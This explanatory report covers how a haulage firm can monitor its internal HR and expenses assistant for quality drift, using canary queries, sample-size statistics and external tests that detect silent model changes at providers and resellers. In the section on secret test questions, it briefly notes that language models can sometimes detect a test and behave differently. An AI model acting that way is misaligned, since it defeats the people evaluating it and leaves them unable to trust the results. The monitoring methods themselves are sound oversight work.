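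Most of the questions should come from the logs, with personal details removed, because engineers tend to write longer and tidier questions than drivers do. TianPan.co (2026) suggests taking 50 to 100 prompts from real traffic and mixing easy cases with some that the assistant got right only after careful prompting. Calder has to deliberately add rare, high-stakes questions, such as those about injuries. Badagi and colleagues also recommend including ambiguous requests and any failure that engineers have already fixed. A fix may have worked only because of how the old model interpreted the prompt, so fixed failures are among the first things to check after a model update.

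For each question, somebody writes down the facts that a correct answer must contain, however it is worded. Those facts should come from the person who owns the policy. If Calder copied the hotel limit from the assistant's document folder, the test would keep accepting £120 until the folder was updated. The leave question also needs a fictitious employee in the HR system whose record always shows exactly six weeks of leave taken, because the right answer for a real employee would change whenever that person went on leave.

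The set needs questions that the assistant should refuse and similar ones that it should answer, because a provider can make a model either too permissive or too cautious. *Provider-Side Safety Drift* (2026), also from TianPan.co, recommends sending fifty to a few hundred such borderline prompts every day and tracking the refusal rate in each category. Its claim that any change in the answers to these fixed prompts must come from the provider is too strong, because an edited system prompt, a new document or chance could also change Ask Calder's answers.

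Grouping questions by risk helps because a fault may affect only one kind of task. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a small manual trial with several Claude models, in which database and login functions stayed stable while tasks that required structured data often failed. One function passed every test on one day and failed a security test the next, and the paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. Chance explains a single flip at least as well, because a model that writes the function safely nine times in ten will pass and then fail in 9% of pairs of consecutive daily tests.

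When the right answer to a question changes, Calder should replace the question with a new one that has the new answer. It should compare scores between two rounds only on the questions they share. If somebody replaces the hotel question on the day finance cuts the limit, the next round will show whether the assistant gives the new limit.

### One round, step by step

A script logs in as the fictitious employee and sends the questions through the same chat system that employees use. Sending them straight to the model provider would be easier, but it would bypass the system prompt, document search and leave lookup. A customer who tested Anthropic's API directly during the Claude Code episode of 2026 would have seen normal answers throughout, because the three harmful changes did not affect the API.

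Even tests through the real product need to resemble real use. A one-question test of Claude Code would have missed the bug that deleted earlier reasoning, because it affected only sessions left idle. A few canary queries should therefore be longer conversations with a pause in the middle. The test account must also get the same version as employees. If Calder's vendor updates the depots a week before head office, a test account registered at head office will miss any problems the update causes at the depots that week.

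The script sends each question several times because the answers vary. Each repeat should start a new conversation so that the previous answer isn't in the model's context, and the repeats should be spread over the day.

To grade the answers, Badagi and colleagues recommend using simple programs wherever possible, and an LLM judge or a person for the rest. A program can check that an answer contains the number 18 and links to the 2026 handbook, but an LLM or a person has to judge whether an explanation of the accident procedure is complete. Some errors, such as Ask Calder stating the wrong allowance, should fail an answer outright, even if it scores high for clarity.

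The company then compares each question's results with the baseline. Badagi and colleagues sort repeated results into consistent passes, consistent failures (more than half of the runs fail) and "flaky" cases in between. A question that used to pass every time and now passes three times in five is worth investigating even if the overall score has hardly changed.

Finally, the script stores the full answers with the same version details as an ordinary log entry, so that a new judge can grade them again. It should also label the requests as tests. Ask Calder gets about 6,000 real questions a month, so 500 unlabeled canary answers a day would outnumber them and distort every usage figure.

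Some events should trigger a round of canary queries immediately. The *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* lists a change of provider or model version, a change to prompt templates or to how the search ranks documents, and a major update to the documents. Employers don't learn of every change, so they also need to run the queries on a schedule. Badagi and colleagues recommend running tests at least daily.

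*PRISM* (2026), a testing system for assistants on the commercial platform Yellow.ai, reruns all its tests every day. If a test that used to pass now fails, PRISM treats this as drift and writes a revised prompt for an operator to approve. This rule can cause false alarms if each test runs only once. With 100 tests that each pass 98% of the time, about two will fail on an average day when nothing has changed, and the operator will be asked to approve repairs to a prompt that works.

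### How many answers a round needs

Suppose Ask Calder answers 90% of questions correctly and a fault reduces this to 85%. The number of answers needed to detect the fall depends on two conventions, which Gan (2025), in *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research*, sets out. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a real change of the expected size. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates before and after the change, each round needs

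n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

independent answers, where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. For a fall from 90% to 85%, the bracket is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175 and the squared difference is 0.0025, which gives about 680.

The difference is squared, so small falls are expensive to detect. The last two rows of this table use the lowest and highest shares of misrouted requests from Anthropic's 2025 routing fault, and assume that every misrouted request gets a wrong answer:

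| What happens | Success rate | Answers needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| A moderate decline | 90% → 85% | About 680 |
| A smaller decline | 90% → 88% | About 3,800 |
| 0.8% of requests misrouted | 90% → 89.3% | About 28,000 |
| 16% of requests misrouted | 90% → 75.6% | About 100 |

Ask Calder would take more than four months to receive 28,000 questions from employees. Assuming that every misrouted request fails is also generous, since Claude's answers from the wrong servers were worse but often still usable. If only half of the misrouted requests failed, a round would need about 111,000 answers. A set of 100 questions, each asked once, would reliably detect only a fall to about 75% or lower. That is enough to catch an alias moving to an unsuitable model, but not most of the faults that Anthropic described.

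Very easy questions can help detect rare faults. In the 0.8% case, the failures are hard to see because the assistant already gets 10% of the questions wrong. Suppose Calder instead picks questions that Ask Calder gets wrong only once in 10,000 answers. With 200 answers, there is an 80% chance that at least one will go to a wrong server and fail, but only a 2% chance of seeing a failure when nothing is wrong. This works only if the fault is bad enough to spoil easy answers, so it would catch stray Thai characters or a lost handbook but probably not slightly weaker reasoning.

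### Asking the same questions again

The formula assumes that answers are independent, as if Calder drew fresh questions for each round. Canary queries repeat the same questions, so each question can be compared with itself across rounds. This makes comparisons more sensitive because it removes the variation caused by differences in difficulty between questions.

For example, suppose Calder asks the same 200 questions in March and June, and 180 answers are right in March but only 169 in June. If the company compares only the totals, it would find that a difference at least this large arises by chance about 10% of the time, so the drop isn't significant at the 5% level. But suppose 14 questions went from right to wrong and three went from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 3 would occur only about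 1.3% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. It is one of the methods in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free program that compares two sets of test results question by question.

The benefit depends on how many questions flip in each direction. If the score falls from 90% to 85% because 8% of questions get worse and 3% get better, Calder needs about 340 questions instead of 680. If 5% get worse and none get better, about 150 are enough.

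Asking each question several times also helps, up to a point. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from Anthropic, gives a formula that covers both pairing and repetition:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) ÷ δ².

Here n is the number of different questions, δ is the drop in success rate the company wants to detect, and K_A and K_B are the number of times it asks each question in the two rounds. σ_A² and σ_B² measure how much the answers to one question vary between repeats, and ω² measures how unevenly the change affects different questions. Asking each question more times reduces the contribution of σ_A² and σ_B², but not that of ω².

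This difference matters because a test score can answer two questions. In a 2026 summary of its report NIST AI 800-3, NIST separates accuracy on a fixed set of test questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. To find out whether the assistant has got worse on exactly these canary queries, Calder can ignore ω² and ask them more often. To draw conclusions about other questions that employees ask, it has to include ω². The table shows the smallest fall that 100 questions would reliably detect, taking ω² as 0.02 and each σ² as 0.05:

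| Times each question is asked | Answers per round | Smallest detectable fall, these 100 questions | Smallest detectable fall, all similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 8.9 points | 9.7 points |
| 5 | 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
| 20 | 2,000 | 2.0 points | 4.4 points |

Even with unlimited repeats, the last column would not fall below 4.0 points. After about five repeats, Calder would learn more about its employees' questions by writing new queries than by repeating the existing ones.

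Counting the 500 answers in the middle row as independent would be a mistake. Answers to related questions aren't independent either. If 20 canary queries depend on one page of the handbook and the search stops finding that page, all 20 fail together, so they provide little more information than one question would. In a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true uncertainty was three times what a calculation ignoring the grouping would suggest. Answers from one session can also be linked. Because of the sticky routing in Anthropic's 2025 fault, a script that sent every query in one session might have reached only healthy servers.

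Miller advises against lowering the temperature for tests to reduce variation in the answers. At temperature zero, the assistant may always get a question right that it normally gets right 60% of the time, and always get one wrong that it normally gets right 40% of the time. The answers become more repeatable, but engineers can no longer use them to estimate how often employees get a correct one.

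Testing many subjects separately causes more false alarms. If Calder tests ten subjects at the 5% level, there is a 40% chance that at least one will seem to have changed when none has. Corrections for this require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. Chandrahas applied one to a published ranking of nine models on 14,042 questions, and three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were no longer significant. A paired test might have confirmed some of those gaps, but Chandrahas couldn't pair the answers because the published data gave only total scores. Daily rounds multiply false alarms in the same way, and repeated testing over time needs its own methods.

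### Morgan Stanley's adviser assistant

Morgan Stanley has an internal assistant that uses the firm's procedures and research to answer financial advisers' questions. *How Morgan Stanley deploys AI that actually works* (Mishra, 2025) is a podcast transcript in which Kaitlin Elliott, who leads the bank's generative AI team, describes how the bank tests the assistant. Scale AI, which published the transcript, sells data labeling and evaluation services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

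The bank built its first version in September 2022 and piloted the assistant for nine months. Elliott's team first tried to grade answers to a thousand questions automatically with cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning, but "it literally told us nothing". That is unsurprising, since "you get 16 weeks" and "you get 18 weeks" are very similar sentences that give different answers. The team then chose 500 questions as a regression set, a fixed set of tests for checking whether a change has broken something, and ran it every time it wanted to change the assistant. Many early faults were in the document search, so engineers would add a search rule, run the 500 questions and see how much had improved or broken.

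The team also checks real conversations. Elliott said it might review a hundred questions a day, with human annotators using written criteria to judge whether the answer was accurate and complete, whether the assistant found the right article, and whether a better one existed. The annotators also sort problems by cause. If the assistant keeps retrieving old articles, for instance, the rule that filters by date has probably stopped working. The team watches the daily trend and treats results outside the normal range as a strong sign that something has broken. It also uses AI to grade more answers than people can.

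OpenAI, which supplies the model, describes "daily testing with a regression suite of sample questions" in an undated customer story, *Morgan Stanley uses AI evals to shape the future of financial services*. Elliott, however, said that the bank ran the 500 questions in response to changes and that the daily work was human grading. The bank may have done both at different times, or OpenAI's description may have merged the two activities. Elliott's account is the better one to rely on because it is more detailed and comes from the person responsible.

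Neither account includes an example of a decline that the tests caught after launch, or the number they missed. The two-proportion formula gives a rough estimate of the tests' sensitivity. If 80% of answers are normally good, comparing one day's 100 graded answers with another day's would reliably detect a fall of about 18 points. Comparing two working weeks, with 500 answers each, would detect a fall of seven or eight points. The daily sample can reveal a large decline quickly, but a moderate one would take weeks of data to confirm.

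Few employers could copy this. Calder has no team of annotators, and grading a hundred answers a day would take one person several hours. Calder could run a smaller regression set automatically and have someone in HR grade 20 real answers a week, but then only large declines would show up quickly.

### Stale tests, tuning and unforeseen failures

A fixed set of canary queries gradually stops resembling what employees ask. If Calder wrote its queries at launch, most would be full sentences about expenses, and the assistant could score 95% on them while misreading drivers' four-word messages. Calder can address this by regularly replacing some of the questions, but the score can then rise because the new questions are easier. It should run the old and new questions side by side for a few rounds to distinguish the effect of the replacement from a change in the assistant. It can also keep a few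 questions permanently for long-term comparisons.

Teams also tune their assistants to the test, often without meaning to. Each time an engineer adjusts the prompt until the failing questions pass, the score becomes a little less informative about questions outside the test. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists the symptoms: high test scores with poor results in real use, and failures when somebody rewords a test question. Morgan Stanley runs the same 500 questions at every change, which would expose it to this problem, although its daily grading of real conversations provides a check.

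Calder can keep some canary queries secret from the people who adjust the assistant. HR could write 50 secret questions and show the IT team only the total score. If the score on the known questions rises from 85% to 95% while the score on the secret ones stays at 85%, IT has mostly tuned the prompt to the known questions. PYMNTS reported in July 2026 that NIST is applying the same principle on a larger scale, with a new evaluation program that uses datasets model developers can't see. Secrecy is harder to maintain at Calder because every question passes through the vendor's software, where the vendor's engineers may be able to read it. Language models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently, which is another reason to make canary queries look like ordinary requests.

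People can write tests only for failures they think of. Anthropic's first tests of its length limit for Claude Code, for example, missed the loss that a broader set later found. Canary queries catch some unforeseen causes, because the person who wrote the leave question didn't need to imagine that the overnight indexing job would stop. But they catch a cause only if it affects the answer to a question in the set. If the job stops and only the pension rules have changed since, a set without a pension question won't reveal the problem.

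Adding more questions narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Badagi and colleagues recommend exploratory testing, in which people try to break the assistant in new ways, and adding every real incident to the question set. Someone has to notice an incident before it can be added, and at Calder that will usually be an employee who got a bad answer.

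## Detecting a change in the provider's model from outside

When Ask Calder's score on its canary queries falls, the cause could be a new document, an edited system prompt or a different model. Calder can narrow this down by sending test requests straight to the provider's endpoint, without the harness, and comparing the answers with those it saved when it approved the assistant. These tests don't need correct answers, and some send only a single letter.

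The tests have to go to the endpoint that the assistant uses. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that Microsoft's cloud applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so the same model can behave differently on the two. The vendor of Ask Calder probably holds the account with the provider, so either the vendor runs the tests or Calder opens its own account on the same platform with the same settings.

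### What a model name promises

Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model developers and seven hosting companies on what they disclose about changes after release. All nine developers use versioned names, but only five document a name that customers can use to stay on one fixed version, and only two publish which version each alias currently points to. None gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request is the one in its published safety tests. Calder's log records the model name in each response, but the provider supplies that name. One person did the scoring, so some scores may be debatable, but wherever every company scored zero, the researchers searched specifically for counterexamples.

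One name can refer to many models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. OpenAI sends requests for "gpt-5.6" to GPT-5.6 Sol, so the shorter name is an alias even though it looks like a version. Providers also retire names. For example, OpenAI set July 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for "gpt-5.1-codex".

Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an existing model ID. In September 2025, its *all models* page described versions with the same date as identical on every platform. That same month, a routing fault affected customers on different platforms at very different rates, so they were not getting equally good answers even though the model files may well have been identical.

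Replicate, a hosting company, goes further than the others by labeling each deployment with a code computed from the deployed files and letting customers keep requesting that exact version. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names.

### Model equality testing

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats the problem as a comparison of two samples. The customer collects several answers to each of about 25 prompts from the endpoint under test and compares them with a reference set of the same size. For an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, the customer can generate the reference set by running their own copy. For a closed model, the reference set has to be answers saved earlier from the same endpoint, so the test can't detect a change that happened before those answers were collected.

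A program then takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token. If m(P, Q) is the average number of matches between an old answer and a new one, and m(P, P) and m(Q, Q) are the averages within each sample, the statistic is

m(P, P) + m(Q, Q) − 2 · m(P, Q).

Suppose two March answers match at 30 of 50 positions on average, and so do two June answers, but a March answer and a June answer match at only 26. The statistic is 30 + 30 − 2 × 26 = 8. If nothing had changed, it would be close to zero.

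Even if the model hasn't changed, the statistic is rarely exactly zero, so the customer needs to know how large it can get by chance. A permutation test pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups, recomputes the statistic and repeats this many times. If only 1% of the random splits give a value at least as large as the original one, chance is an unlikely explanation.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had altered. With ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, it typically detected an alteration in 77% of trials. The alterations included watermarking, which hides a statistical pattern in the text, and quantization, which stores the weights with fewer digits to save money. When they replaced one model with another, the test nearly always detected the swap, except between closely related models in Meta's Llama family, where it detected about three-quarters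 of swaps.

"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests, run in the summer of 2024, of 31 commercial endpoints that offered Llama models at nine companies. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released weights. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 was. Each test cost less than a dollar. Percy Liang, a co-author, is also a co-founder of Together.ai, one of the nine companies and one of the few with no flagged endpoints. According to the paper, which discloses his role, the company didn't see the results before publication.

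The main drawback is cost. One test is cheap, but hourly checks need thousands of long answers a week.

### Tracking log probabilities

A model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, but an ordinary answer shows only the token the software drew. Some endpoints also return log probabilities for the most likely tokens, usually the top 5 to 20. A log probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1, so a probability of 90% becomes −0.11 and one of 0.1% becomes −6.9. A response with these numbers contains much more information than the drawn token alone.

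Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use them in a very cheap test. They send the letter "x", ask for one token of output and record the log probabilities. These fluctuate slightly between identical requests, for the same reasons that answers do at temperature zero, so the researchers repeat the request and average the values for each token. If āᵢ is the old average for token i, b̄ᵢ the new one and n the number of different tokens seen, the statistic is

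S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|.

For example, if three tokens averaged −0.20, −1.80 and −4.00 last week and average −0.26, −1.60 and −4.10 this week, S is (0.06 + 0.20 + 0.10) ÷ 3, or 0.12. If a token drops out of the returned list, it gets the lowest value on that list. A permutation test again shows whether S is larger than chance would explain.

A one-letter prompt can be enough to detect a change because further training or quantization usually alters weights throughout the model, which shifts the probabilities of the first token after almost any prompt. Longer prompts improved detection by only about one percentage point.

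To compare methods, the researchers built TinyChange, a benchmark of slightly altered models. They took five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights and made 58 altered copies of each. They trained some copies further, using 1 to 512 example conversations, either fully or with LoRA, a lighter technique that changes the model less. In other copies, they deleted some of the weights or added random noise to them.

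The detection score in the table is the chance that comparing the original model with an altered copy gives a larger statistic than comparing it with itself. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The costs are for one sample per prompt every hour, at $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which the paper gives as the price of GPT-4.1.

| Method | Detection score (95% range) | Cost per year |
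|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model equality testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The ranges for the first two methods overlap, so the overall scores are better evidence that log probability tracking is cheap than that it is more accurate. It did do better on the smallest changes, reliably detecting when about 0.1% of the weights were deleted, compared with about 6% for the algebra questions and 50% for model equality testing. No method detected light LoRA training well.

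The low score for model equality testing is consistent with the 77% that Gao and colleagues reported, because most TinyChange alterations are much smaller than the ones they tested. Chauvin and colleagues designed both the benchmark and its top-ranked method, but they published the code, so others can check the comparison.

### Hourly checks of 189 endpoints

Each request cost so little that Chauvin and colleagues could monitor 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They collected more than 1.7 million responses. Not every endpoint was available for the whole period, so the observation time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years.

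For each endpoint, they compared 24 consecutive hourly samples with the 24 before them. They reported a change only if S exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint. The second condition prevented false alarms on endpoints that always fluctuate a lot.

They found 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints and seven providers. This is 0.86 per endpoint per year, but the rate varied widely:

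| Provider | Changes per year | Changes found | Years of observation | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 4.1 | 14 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 3.2 | 18 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 1.1 | 4 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 8.2 | 36 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 13.0 | 71 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 2.8 | 14 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 19 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 1.8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

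All but three of the changes affected open-weight models. The hosting company chooses the software, hardware and numerical precision used to run these models, so their behavior can change even though the weights are public and fixed.

In June and July 2025, the researchers asked some of the providers about the changes they had seen by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed or denied a specific change, so nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 37 were real or what caused them.

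The rule probably missed many smaller changes. An S of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, which is a large shift. The rule also compares one day with the next, so it could miss a change if a provider moved its traffic to a new model over two weeks. It detected no changes in OpenAI's endpoints, which is encouraging, but if changes are independent and equally likely at any time, 6.9 years without one is still compatible with a rate of about 0.4 per endpoint per year.

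The study covers only endpoints that return log probabilities, and Anthropic and Google were not among the ten providers.

### Inputs on which two tokens nearly tie

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes another method, B3IT, which gets similar sensitivity from ordinary text. It searches for prompts, called border inputs, after which two tokens have almost exactly the same score. At a low temperature, a tiny change in the model then determines which token appears.

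Suppose that after some prompt, the tokens "Yes" and "No" both score 5.00, and every other token scores far less. Each appears half the time at any temperature. The provider then trains the model a little further, which raises the score of "No" to 5.05. The formula for turning scores into probabilities gives:

| Temperature | Chance of "No" before | Chance of "No" after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 51.2% |
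| 0.01 | 50% | 99.3% |

At temperature 1, Calder would need about 25,000 answers per round to detect the change reliably. At 0.01, 15 answers are enough. If Calder asks five such prompts three times each, the chance that all five give three identical answers is about 0.1% before the change and 90% after it. At this lower temperature, an ordinary prompt, where one token leads by a full point, would give the same answer before and after the change.

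Exact ties should almost never occur, but rounding and small fluctuations in the servers make near-ties behave like them. The researchers find near-ties by sending very short prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. They collect 50 answers to each of five of these border inputs as a baseline. Each later check needs only three new answers per prompt. The test statistic is the average difference between each answer's share in the baseline and its share in the new sample.

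On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached a detection score of 0.90 for $2.20 a year. Model equality testing, also run at temperature zero to make it more sensitive, scored 0.61 for a similar cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year.

The search worked on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, the researchers checked 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public record that the hosting company Together AI had redirected requests for an older Mistral model to a different, larger one on January 29, 2026. The researchers chose mostly cheap endpoints, so the trial provides little evidence about how often the most expensive models change.

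Border inputs are specific to a model, so Calder would have to search for new ones after each change. B3IT also requires access to the first token the model generates. It failed on two Amazon endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the first visible token comes only after that reasoning. *AgentProv* (2026) instead tests which tools a model calls, since most commercial agent platforms show tool calls even when they hide reasoning.

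### Behavioral fingerprints

Leshin and colleagues use the same prompts for every model, so their Stability Monitor doesn't have to search for prompts. It sends 800 requests, each a few tokens long, and an embedding model turns every answer into a list of numbers. These lists, grouped by prompt, are the endpoint's fingerprint.

To compare two fingerprints, the program computes an energy distance for each prompt and adds them up. If X and X′ are two old answers, Y and Y′ two new ones, and d the average distance between their lists of numbers, the energy distance is

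2 · d(X, Y) − d(X, X′) − d(Y, Y′).

This is the same comparison as in model equality testing, but it uses distances instead of matches. It compares meanings, so two answers that say the same thing in different words count as close. A permutation test turns the total into a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance.

The monitor takes a new fingerprint every few hours and compares it with the baseline. It combines the p-values from these comparisons using e-values, a way of adding up evidence that remains valid no matter how often the monitor checks. Once the evidence passes a threshold, the monitor reports a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

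In trials on models that Leshin and colleagues ran themselves, the monitor needed only one check to detect a new model family, a new model version, different software for running the model, or weights stored at lower precision. It also detected a change at the hosting company Parasail in December 2025, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Such monitors rarely get outside confirmation that a detected change was real, though this one may not have harmed customers.

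Leshin and colleagues don't give a price for a fingerprint. At the prices in the TinyChange comparison, one would cost about 10 cents if each request used 20 input tokens and five output tokens. Taking one every four hours would cost about $210 a year. Changing the embedding model would also cause a false alarm, so Calder should keep the original answers and re-embed them all if it has to switch.

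### Resellers and company gateways

Some companies buy access through a reseller that offers many models under one account, and others send all requests through a gateway. Either way, another business or program can switch the model. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) test for such switches with five questions that ask the model to pick an option from a short list, such as a number, letter or color. When models choose "at random", they favor some options over others, and the favored options differ between models.

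The auditor first asks each question 1,000 times at a trusted endpoint, usually the developer's own API, and stores the counts. It then asks the reseller each question 50 times. A chi-squared test, which compares the observed counts with those expected if both endpoints had the same habits, gives a p-value pⱼ for each of the J questions. The test combines them as

T = (1/J) Σⱼ tan[π(½ − pⱼ)],

and converts T into a single p-value. A very small pⱼ becomes a very large number, so one revealing question can outweigh several uninformative ones. If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined p-value is 0.005.

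Miao and colleagues tested each of 16 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, as a substitute for every other. For the four claimed models they analyzed most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time. Each audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, after a one-time cost of up to 96 cents for the trusted answers.

The answers can also show how often a gateway uses a second model. Some gateways send requests to a fallback model when the first is busy. In simulations with an even mix of two models, each model's estimated share was typically off by about six percentage points with 50 answers per question and three with 200.

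A gateway that serves the promised model can still fail the test. When the researchers kept the model the same and changed only the settings or the system prompt, even minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter answer limit, often caused false alarms for some models. DeepSeek's model failed at least 99% of the time when told to answer directly or in a set format. Ask Calder's vendor adds a long system prompt to every request, so comparing the assistant's answers with the bare model's would almost certainly show a difference. Calder would need to collect the trusted answers with the same system prompt and settings, or compare the gateway's answers with its earlier ones. In the second case, an alarm might mean that the vendor had edited the prompt, which Calder would also want to know.

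A dishonest reseller could recognize the five questions and send only those to the real model. Varying the wording and hiding the questions among normal requests would make this harder, but each new wording requires new trusted answers.

### Which methods still work in late 2026

The cheapest methods depend on features that providers are withdrawing. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues got log probabilities from 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers. The 164 included all of xAI's models on the service, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series and many open-weight models.

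OpenAI's newer models are more restrictive about log probabilities. Developers in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reported that models in the GPT-5 series rejected requests for them because they were reasoning models, though GPT-5.1 still returned some values. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI allows log probabilities only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference says that newer reasoning models may not support every setting. Calder can check whether its own endpoint returns log probabilities with one request. An open-weight model is the safest choice for tracking log probabilities, because a company can run it with software that returns them.

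B3IT has a similar problem with temperature. Anthropic returns an error if a customer sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept custom values either. A developer in the thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* found the same restriction on GPT-5 nano. These models still have near-ties, but at temperature 1 the near-ties are no longer sensitive enough to be useful.

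| Method | Needs log probabilities | Needs a low temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | No | No |
| Log probability tracking | Yes | No |
| B3IT | No | Yes |
| Behavioral fingerprints | No | No |
| Multiple-choice questions for resellers | No | No |

For an assistant on a current Claude or GPT model, the multiple-choice questions are probably the best option. They work at the default temperature, and Calder could repeat them every week and compare the counts with its earlier counts. Miao and colleagues tested the method on different models rather than on small updates to one model, so it may miss the subtle changes that the log probability method detects.

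Contracts can also limit this testing. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on using the service to compete. A developer is unlikely to enforce such terms against a haulage firm for checking its own assistant, but Cohere's terms prohibit use for "any other benchmarking", so a company should read its contract or ask for permission.

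### What to conclude from an alarm or from silence

These methods detect that the outputs have changed but not whether they have become better or worse, so an improved model triggers the same alarm as a damaged one. At one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, and Chauvin and colleagues thought the likely cause was a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens.

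Larger changes in a model's answers are more likely to matter, but the relationship is loose. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two endpoints' answers explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) measures average and extreme shifts separately, and suggests that extreme shifts may matter more for completing long tasks correctly.

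After an alarm, Calder should therefore run its canary queries and have someone read a sample of recent answers. If quality has held up, it can save a new baseline and carry on. If a provider makes changes regularly, as Nebius does, a very sensitive monitor could make these checks tiresome, so Calder may prefer a threshold that ignores the smallest changes.

If the monitor finds nothing, a complete change of model is unlikely, but a partial fault is still possible. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of requests in August 2025, a check with 15 requests would have had an 89% chance of never reaching the wrong servers. Methods that check only the first token can miss a model that starts its answers as before but ends them sooner. Log probabilities may also look normal if the fault is in the later step that picks a token, as one of Anthropic's faults was.

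The monitor also can't detect anything in the harness, because its requests bypass the harness. It would find no change if the vendor edited the system prompt, the indexing job stopped or a policy document went out of date.

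## Reports and other signals from employees

Tests of the provider's endpoint skip the assistant's harness, but employees use the whole assistant and ask questions that nobody thought to put in a canary set. One complaint can therefore reveal a fault that every automatic test missed. But most bad answers lead to no complaint, so a company that receives few reports can't assume that its assistant works well.

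### Channels for reporting a bad answer

Many assistants have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. Clicking one takes a second, and the software can link the rating to the right log entry, but the rating doesn't explain what was wrong. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an assistant that the chipmaker NVIDIA runs for its more than 30,000 employees. Clicking a thumb opens a form with questions about the answer's sources, relevance and clarity. Most people left only the rating, and some of those who commented misidentified the cause of the problem.

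In Claude Code, a programmer can type "/feedback" to send Anthropic the full conversation, including code. Because the report goes to Anthropic, the programmer's IT department may never hear of the problem. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the command is off by default for customers who reach Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Claude Code also asks some users how the session is going. It records only their rating, but may then ask separately for permission to upload the transcript. An employer that blocks this traffic to Anthropic can still send the ratings to its own monitoring system.

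Help-desk tickets reach the employer, but they take several minutes to write, and a screenshot of a wrong answer doesn't identify the matching log entry. In a chat channel, colleagues can reply that they had the same problem, which helps to distinguish a recurring fault from a one-off error, but few people would post a question about sick pay there. Periodic surveys reach employees who never click a feedback button, but someone who says in September that the assistant has got worse probably can't say whether the decline began in June or August.

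A company can also name a few testers who agree to report every problem they meet. Because they report consistently, a rise in their complaints is better evidence that the assistant has changed than a rise in everyone else's. Over time, however, testers learn to phrase questions in ways that work, so they may stop meeting problems that other employees still have. Calder would need at least one driver among its testers and would have to replace some of them every few months.

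### From a complaint to a diagnosis

Suppose the planner who was told "16 weeks" on June 9 clicks thumbs-down and types, "HR says 18." The button attaches the request number. An engineer opens the log entry, sees that the search ranked the 2025 handbook above the 2026 one, and asks HR to remove the old file. After HR removes it, the engineer asks the assistant the same question several more times, adds the question to the canary set, and tells the planner about the fix.

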